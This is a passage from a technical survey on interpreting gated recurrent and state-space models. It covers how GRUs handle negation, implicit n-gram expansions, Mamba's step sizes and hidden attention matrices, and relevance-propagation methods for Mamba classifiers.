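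Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee the same decisions. The GRU misclassifies 4.16% of the Yelp test reviews and the best rebuilt model 4.37%. They could disagree on anywhere from 0.21% of reviews, if the rebuilt model repeats all of the GRU's mistakes, to 8.53%, if they share none. The rebuilt model learned its weights from the review labels, not from the GRU's outputs, so nothing forced the two to agree. It is also more accurate than the LSTM on Yelp, but that doesn't mean it explains the LSTM completely. A more direct test would put the GRU's own measured Jacobians and decay times into the formula and compare the resulting logit with the GRU's on each review.

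The results on IMDB are less clear. The GRU beats the bag of words by only 0.16 points, so there is almost no advantage to explain, and the rebuilt model beats the GRU by more than a point. The LSTM has a real advantage over the bag of words, and the rebuilt model recovers about 60% of it. Perhaps the LSTM learned some other use of context that helps on IMDB and the GRU did not, but accuracy figures can't show whether this is true.

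The analysis also doesn't attribute the effect to particular gates, although the GRU's formula could be used to do so. The term containing $\partial z_t/\partial x_t$ is zero at the fixed point $h^*$, so its contribution after "not" is part of $\Delta J^{\text{inp}}$ and could be calculated for each modifier. An intervention could then test the result by giving "bad" the update gate values it would have had without "not" while keeping the displaced state. If "bad" still lost its negative effect, the change in those gate values would not be the cause. The displaced state could still act through the gate term, which depends on each unit's value as well as on the gate.

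Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, addressed the difficulties of linearizing around fixed points. They trained the recurrent network together with a second model that switches between linear rules, and an additional function learned to pick out the fixed points. They tested the method on two synthetic tasks. Because the method changes training, it can't directly explain an already trained classifier.

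### The same interaction as word sequences

Sun and Lu (2022), in *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence*, approached the interaction from the other side. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured how the old state changes the effect of a word. Sun and Lu measured how a word changes what the network does with the old state. They expanded the update around an old state of zero:

$$h_t \approx g(x_t) + A(x_t)\, h_{t-1}.$$

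The vector $g(x_t)$ is the state after the word $x_t$ when the old state is zero, and $A(x_t)$ is the recurrent Jacobian for that word. After "not bad", the state is roughly $g(\text{bad}) + A(\text{bad})\,g(\text{not})$. The second term represents the two-word phrase. If $A$ were the same for every word, "not" would make the same contribution whatever word followed it. Over a longer text, the same approximation has one term for each run of consecutive words that ends at the current word.

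For their GRU, which applies the reset gate after the matrix $U_h$ instead of before it, and leaving out the biases,

$$A(x) = \mathrm{diag}(z) + \mathrm{diag}\big((1-z)\odot(1-\tilde{h}^2)\odot r\big)\,U_h - \mathrm{diag}\big(\tilde{h}\odot z\odot(1-z)\big)\,U_z ,$$

with the gates and candidate computed from the word alone. The terms correspond to copying the old state, rewriting it through the candidate, and letting it change the update gate. A plain network has only $\mathrm{diag}(1-\tanh^2(Wx))\,U$. Gates thus give each word more ways to treat what came before it.

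Sun and Lu trained networks on positive and negative phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and scored 73 positive and 47 negative adjectives, alone and after "not". In the GRU and the LSTM, the phrase term usually had the opposite sign to the adjective. A model built from the plain network's $A$ and $g$ failed to reverse negative adjectives. In a five-class version, networks trained on the last state handled "very" much worse than "not", possibly because "not" appeared 4,601 times in training and "very" only 1,729. Training on the average of all the states instead helped with both words.

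They also trained classifiers that used only the expansion, without the rest of the network's nonlinearity.

| Classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | AG News topics | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 84.9% | 91.6% | 87.2% |
| GRU expansion only | 85.3% | 91.3% | 89.6% |
| LSTM | 84.4% | 91.5% | 88.7% |
| LSTM expansion only | 85.4% | 91.3% | 89.2% |
| Plain network | 79.7% | 87.5% | 66.7% |
| Plain expansion only | 80.8% | Did not converge | Did not converge |

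The gated expansions matched or beat the full networks on sentiment, which supports the idea that products of a word and the old state are enough for these tasks. They were slightly worse at predicting the next word, with a perplexity of 111.1 on the Penn Treebank compared with 110.1 for the GRU. As with the improved bag of words, Sun and Lu trained the expansions from scratch, so similar accuracy does not show how closely they match the original network's behavior. The approximation also assumes that the old state is small, which is not true of a unit that has stored a value near 1 or −1.

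*Unraveling Feature Extraction Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and Lu, 2023), a later theoretical study, reaches a related conclusion for infinitely wide networks. Simple convolutional and self-attention models mostly learned scores for individual words, while models that multiply word representations were better at learning word sequences. None of the models had the gates of an LSTM or a GRU, so the result is stronger evidence for the importance of multiplication than for any account of a particular gate.

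Large Transformers handle negation differently from GRUs in at least one respect. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that attention first carries information about "not" to the word it negates. The model then constructs a representation of the negated meaning and, to a lesser extent, suppresses the original one. In a GRU that reads from left to right, "not" has to change the state before the negated word arrives, so that a word like "bad" then has a different effect.

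## Gates in state-space and linear recurrent models

When a GRU or an LSTM reads "not bad", the state after "not" helps set the gates at "bad". Many newer recurrent models instead compute each gate from the current input alone, mainly for speed. A GRU can't compute its gates at step 100 until it has the state from step 99, whereas a network whose gates depend only on the inputs can process a whole training sequence in parallel. The change also makes a single layer easier to explain.

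### Mamba's step size

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, started from state-space models, which treat the state as a quantity that changes continuously according to $h'(t) = A h(t) + B x(t)$. To read a sequence, the model holds each input constant for a length of time $\Delta_t$, the step size, and works out where the state ends up:

$$
\begin{aligned}
h_t &= \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t, \\
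\bar{A}_t &= \exp(\Delta_t A), \qquad \bar{B}_t = (\Delta_t A)^{-1}\big(\exp(\Delta_t A) - I\big)\,\Delta_t B_t .
\end{aligned}
$$

$A$ is diagonal with negative entries, so each coordinate of the state decays separately. Earlier state-space models used the same $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ at every step, but Mamba computes all three from the current input. A large $\Delta_t$ clears the old state and writes the input, while a small one keeps the state and adds little of the input. $B_t$ adjusts what enters the state, and $C_t$ adjusts what the layer reads from it.

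The link with ordinary gates is exact in a special case. Let the state be a single number, with $A = -1$ and $B = 1$, and let $\Delta_t = \ln(1 + e^{a_t})$, where $a_t$ is a linear function of the input. Then $\bar{A}_t = e^{-\Delta_t} = 1 - \sigma(a_t)$ and $\bar{B}_t = 1 - e^{-\Delta_t} = \sigma(a_t)$. With $g_t = \sigma(a_t)$, the update becomes

$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t .$$

This is the gated average that Tallec and Ollivier derived from changes of speed, but with the tanh and the recurrent weights removed. As in their version, a value of $g$ near 1 writes the input to the state. *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (2026) uses the same pair of complementary gates to study how Mamba learns.

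In the full model, a coordinate's memory span depends on both $\Delta$ and its entry $A_n$. Each step multiplies the coordinate by $e^{-\Delta |A_n|}$, so its span is $1/(\Delta |A_n|)$ steps. By default, Gu and Dao start the entries of $A$ at −1, −2, −3 and so on. With 16 coordinates and $\Delta = 0.1$, a single channel starts with spans from 10 steps down to 0.6.

Each Mamba block also has an output gate, which multiplies the result of the recurrence by a function of the current input. Gu and Dao tested the output gate and the input-dependent recurrence separately and together on a task in which the network had to copy tokens scattered at random among irrelevant ones. Accuracy was 18.3% with neither, 56.4% with only the output gate, 97.0% with only the input-dependent recurrence, and 99.8% with both. The output gate is a poor substitute for an input-dependent recurrence because it can't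 affect what the state keeps from one step to the next.

### Other gated linear memories

*Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024) simplifies the GRU and LSTM in a similar way. Its minGRU, which Fan and colleagues used for temporal XOR, keeps the GRU's update gate but computes it from the current input alone. The minLSTM also uses only the current input to compute its forget gate, which scales the old state, and its input gate, which scales the candidate state.

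*xLSTM* (2024) introduces two variants that differ on exactly this point. The sLSTM keeps the recurrent connections between hidden states, so its gates still depend on the past state. The mLSTM drops them and stores a matrix:

$$M_t = f_t\,M_{t-1} + i_t\,v_t k_t^{\top}.$$

The network stores the vector $v_t$ in a memory matrix $M_t$, with the key $k_t$ as its address. Multiplying $M_t$ by a later query $q$ retrieves the stored content. The forget gate scales down the whole matrix, and the input gate sets the strength of the new entry. An xLSTM network can combine these mLSTM blocks with sLSTM blocks, so anyone explaining one has to check which blocks it uses.

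Both variants have exponential gates, and an exponential input gate can exceed 1, so a late input can outweigh everything the network stored before it. The mLSTM compensates with a running normalizer, which *xLSTM-SENet* (2025) writes as $n_t = f_t n_{t-1} + i_t k_t$. Because the input gate can exceed 1, a value of 0.9 doesn't mean it is almost fully open, and saturation counts can't be interpreted in the usual way.

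*Gated Delta Networks* (2024) describes a memory that can replace one stored item without fading the others:

$$M_t = \alpha_t\,M_{t-1}\big(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\big) + \beta_t\,v_t k_t^{\top}.$$

The gate $\alpha_t$ fades all stored content, while $\beta_t$ controls how far new content replaces the content stored under the same key. If the key has length 1 and both gates equal 1, the update erases the old content under that key and leaves content under perpendicular keys intact. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba, as scaling its old state by a single input-dependent factor between 0 and 1, so Mamba-2 cannot selectively erase the content under one key.

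### A layer's output as a weighted sum

When the gates depend only on the layer's inputs, the output is a sum of those inputs with weights that one can write down before calculating any state. Take the special case of Mamba with three inputs and a state that starts at zero:

| Step | Input | Gate $g$ | State | Weight in the final state | Weight × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.288 | 0.288 |
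| 2 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.670 | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.040 | −0.020 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 0.6 | −0.332 | 0.600 | −0.600 |

The last column adds up to the final state, −0.332. The arithmetic is the same as in the unrolled LSTM sum, but it is easier to calculate the effect of changing an input. Suppose we replace the second input with one that has the same content, −0.5, but a gate of 0.9. The first weight falls to 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.032, the second rises to 0.36, and the final state becomes −0.748. The third weight is still 0.6, because the gate at step 3 doesn't depend on the state. In a GRU that gate would change too, and we would have to run the network again to find its new value.

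As in the LSTM sum, an input's term leaves out whatever its gate erases.

The matrix memories have similar weights. In the mLSTM, before normalization, the weight of $v_j$ in the content retrieved at step $T$ is

$$i_j \left(\prod_{k=j+1}^{T} f_k\right) k_j^{\top} q_T .$$

In a gated delta network, the product also contains the factors $I - \beta_k k_k k_k^{\top}$, so a later input with a similar key can reduce an earlier input's weight or change its sign.

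Sums of this kind resemble attention, in which a Transformer combines the contents of different positions using weights it computes from the tokens. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) reports that linear recurrent networks with multiplicative gates can learn to act as linear attention layers, but that LSTMs and GRUs did not learn to do so.

### Attention matrices inside Mamba

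Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, wrote out the weights for a full Mamba channel:

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = C_i\left(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i}\bar{A}_k\right)\bar{B}_j .$$

The matrix of all $\alpha_{ij}$ acts as an attention matrix. Mamba has far more of these matrices than a comparable Transformer. Each layer of a tiny Vision Mamba has 384 channels, each with its own matrix, while a Transformer of similar size has three attention heads per layer. Mamba's weights can also be negative and need not sum to 1.

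Ali and colleagues tested the matrices on Vision Mamba, an image classifier that reads patches of an image as a sequence and predicts the class from an extra classification token. They made three kinds of map. The first averages the matrices over layers. The second, attention rollout, averages them over channels, adds the identity matrix for the skip connections and multiplies the results across layers. The third, Mamba-Attribution, also uses gradients to make the map class-specific. They then blacked out 10% to 90% of the pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve.

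The original weights cover only the recurrence. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, included the rest of the block by writing the layer as

$$y = G\,\alpha\,S\,K\,x .$$

$K$ is the short convolution that mixes neighboring steps before the recurrence. $S$ holds the factor $\sigma(u)$ from the activation function $\mathrm{SiLU}(u) = u\,\sigma(u)$, and $G$ holds the output gate. The same form, with a different $\alpha$, covers two other gated linear models, Griffin and RWKV.

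| Map | Pixels removed first | Transformer | Mamba, recurrence only | Mamba, whole block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | Most relevant (lower is better) | 20.7 | 17.3 | 13.3 |
| Rollout | Most relevant (lower is better) | 20.6 | 18.8 | 12.8 |
| Attribution | Most relevant (lower is better) | 15.4 | 16.6 | 11.4 |
| Raw attention | Least relevant (higher is better) | 40.8 | 34.0 | 47.7 |
| Rollout | Least relevant (higher is better) | 43.5 | 41.9 | 50.0 |
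| Attribution | Least relevant (higher is better) | 48.1 | 39.6 | 51.3 |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison because both describe the same kind of network. Ali and colleagues warn against using the scores to call one architecture more explainable than another, and they suspect that Mamba may simply be more sensitive to blacked-out patches. On a language benchmark, the whole-block version improved one perturbation measure by about 2% and another by more than 10%.

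Wolf and colleagues also compared the maps with outlines of the objects in the images. The overlap was 62.5% when the explanation covered the whole block, 55.8% when it left out the output gate, 50.6% when it left out the convolution, and 53.2% when it covered only the recurrence. Leaving out the activation function made almost no difference. This test measures plausibility more than faithfulness, since a classifier may rely on the background, but it shows how much the map changes when the explanation omits part of the block.

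The maps partly reflect each patch's position. On average across the test set, patches near the classification token influenced it most, so a bright area near that token is weak evidence that the network found something there. Researchers have nonetheless applied the method in other fields. *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* (2025) uses it to explain a Vision Mamba model that assesses how proteins bind.

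### Why relevance propagation fails without changes

In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) adapted layer-wise relevance propagation to Mamba. They began with a basic version, equivalent to multiplying each input by its gradient, and found three places where the total relevance changed on its way back through the network.

Gradient times input distorts relevance at the activation function, the recurrence and the output gate. For an input of 2, SiLU gives 1.76, but the gradient times the input is 2.18, so relevance grows by almost a quarter as it passes back through the activation. In the recurrence, $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ depend on the input, so the gradient also passes through them and adds relevance that doesn't belong to the weighted sum. The output gate is a product, which gradient times input counts twice, as it does in an LSTM.

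MambaLRP treats the sigmoid factor in SiLU and the parameters of the recurrence as constants. At the output gate, it splits relevance equally between the two factors being multiplied. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that this equal split worked better in Mamba than the alternatives, which is surprising because it did little better than chance in Arras and colleagues' tests on LSTMs. A likely reason is that Mamba's output gate can take values outside the range 0 to 1, including large or slightly negative ones, so it can carry content as well as control it.

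They tested the result by replacing inputs in order of relevance and recording the logit of the predicted class. The score is the area under the logit curve when the least relevant inputs are replaced first, minus the area when the most relevant are replaced first. The text networks had 2.8 billion parameters and classified film reviews by sentiment and short biographies by medical occupation.

| Method | Film reviews | Biographies | Images |
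|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −0.04 | −1.43 | −0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.32 | 1.94 | 1.22 |
| Attention rollout | 0.45 | 2.24 | 2.43 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.34 | 5.33 | 2.68 |
| Relevance propagation without the changes | 0.82 | 5.31 | 2.55 |
| MambaLRP | 1.16 | 7.08 | 4.72 |

The logits have different scales, so scores are comparable only within a column. The attention methods in the table use the recurrence-only matrices, so the results don't show whether MambaLRP would also beat the whole-block version.

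Removing one change at a time showed that the recurrence change mattered most. For a smaller network on film reviews, the score fell from 1.98 with all three changes to 1.94 without the SiLU change, 1.72 without the output gate change and 0.58 without the recurrence change.

Holding the recurrence's parameters constant makes the map less noisy, but it brings back a limitation of the signal-only rule for LSTMs, since a word gets no credit for clearing a channel's state with a very large $\Delta$.

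Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used the method to look for gender bias in the occupation classifier. In a smaller network, 5.8% of the five most relevant tokens for the class "nurse" were female-gendered words, and none were male-gendered. Swapping the gendered words in those biographies would show how often these words change the predicted class.

### Step sizes in time-series models

Because a gate in Mamba is easy to record, researchers can be tempted to over-interpret its values. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) withdrew one such interpretation in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*. They had trained a six-layer Mamba on about 21 years of daily data for 50 large American companies. The model predicted returns five days ahead and, through an auxiliary output, classified the market as rising, falling or moving sideways. In an earlier version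 of the study, they had reported the interpretation they later withdrew, that the step sizes in one layer detected crises while those in other layers filtered out noise.

However, three of the network's inputs had also helped to define the market labels, and the auxiliary output had trained the network on those labels directly. Roy and colleagues removed those inputs and the auxiliary output, and used independent labels for the comparison. The average step size was then between 0.717 and 0.732 in every layer and every type of market, and the gap between rising and falling markets was at most about 0.0075. For a state coordinate with $A = -1$, a gap of that size means keeping 48.4% rather than 48.8% of the old state. With more than 200,000 sequences, a difference this small can be statistically significant. The earlier analysis had counted nearly all 512 channels in each layer as carrying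 information about the market.

The hidden states gave a similar result. Roy and colleagues decomposed them with sparse autoencoders, which represent each state as a combination of a few features from a large set. The F1 score for recovering the market label from these features fell from 1.00 to 0.398. An untrained Mamba scored 0.364, and a simple classifier on the raw inputs scored 0.435. Ablating the active features in the last layer raised the prediction error far more than ablating random ones. But the network could not predict returns on new data, so the ablation shows only that the features affect the output.

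In *MambaSL*, Jung and Kim (2026) tested whether time-series classification needs input-dependent gates. They trained single-layer Mamba classifiers on 30 datasets and switched $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ separately between fixed and input-dependent. Average accuracy was 77.4% with all three fixed and 77.1% with all three input-dependent. The best of the eight combinations, at 77.8%, had a fixed $\Delta$. With all three fixed, a past input's weight in the recurrence depends only on how many steps ago it arrived.

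The effect of making parameters input-dependent varied by dataset. On a dataset of ethanol concentration measurements, accuracy rose as Jung and Kim fixed more of the parameters, and the step size $\Delta$ mattered most. They suggest that varying $\Delta$ distorts the chemical signal. An input-dependent $B$ helped on some datasets and hurt on others. Choosing a combination for each dataset raised average accuracy to 79.8%, but some of that gain may come from picking the best of eight combinations under an evaluation protocol with known data leakage.

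As with LSTMs trained without a gate, these results concern what the task requires, not what a particular trained Mamba depends on. The same caution applies to image classifiers, and *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes a dispute over whether they need the recurrence at all, because a network called MambaOut removes it and matches the original on ImageNet. The best-tested attention maps for Mamba may therefore describe a component the task doesn't require.

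### From one layer to the class

Most Mamba classifiers stack many layers, and *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) points out that each block's output becomes the next block's input. When the first layer processes the word "bad", its gates depend only on that word and, through the short convolution, the words just before it. But its output can contain anything the state has kept. The second layer computes its gates from that output, so unlike the first layer's gates, they can depend on a "not" that came much earlier.

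For two layers with one channel each, the result is

$$y^{(2)} = H_2\big(y^{(1)}\big)\,H_1(x)\,x, \qquad y^{(1)} = H_1(x)\,x,$$

where $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the layers' whole-block matrices. For a given sequence, one can multiply the two matrices and get a weight for each word. But changing a word changes $H_1$, then $y^{(1)}$, and then $H_2$. The step-by-step reasoning that worked for the three-step example no longer applies, because an early word can now affect the weights of later ones.

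Real layers also have hundreds of channels, and the linear maps between blocks mix them. Rollout averages the weights over channels before multiplying across layers. If a word has a weight of 1 in one channel and −1 in another, the average is zero, even if the next layer uses only the first channel. MambaLRP keeps the channels separate and follows the linear maps between them, but it must still hold every layer's gates constant.

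A single-layer classifier avoids the stacking problem. Jung and Kim's networks calculate class scores at every time step and combine them with a learned weighting, so one could extend the sum from the input to the final class scores by holding the gates and this weighting fixed. Adding a second or third layer didn't improve their average accuracy, which was 79.8% with one layer and 79.3% with two or three. For some time-series tasks, then, a more transparent network may be just as accurate.

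The perturbation experiments on Vision Mamba and MambaLRP changed the input, so they tested the final map rather than individual weights. To test a single weight in a deeper network, one could subtract $\alpha_{ij} x_j$ from one channel's output in one layer, run the remaining layers as usual and measure the change in the logit. A second run with the later gates held fixed would isolate the direct effect. *Size-Matched Nulls* notes that patching methods developed for Transformers, which copy internal values from one run into another, already work on Mamba language models.
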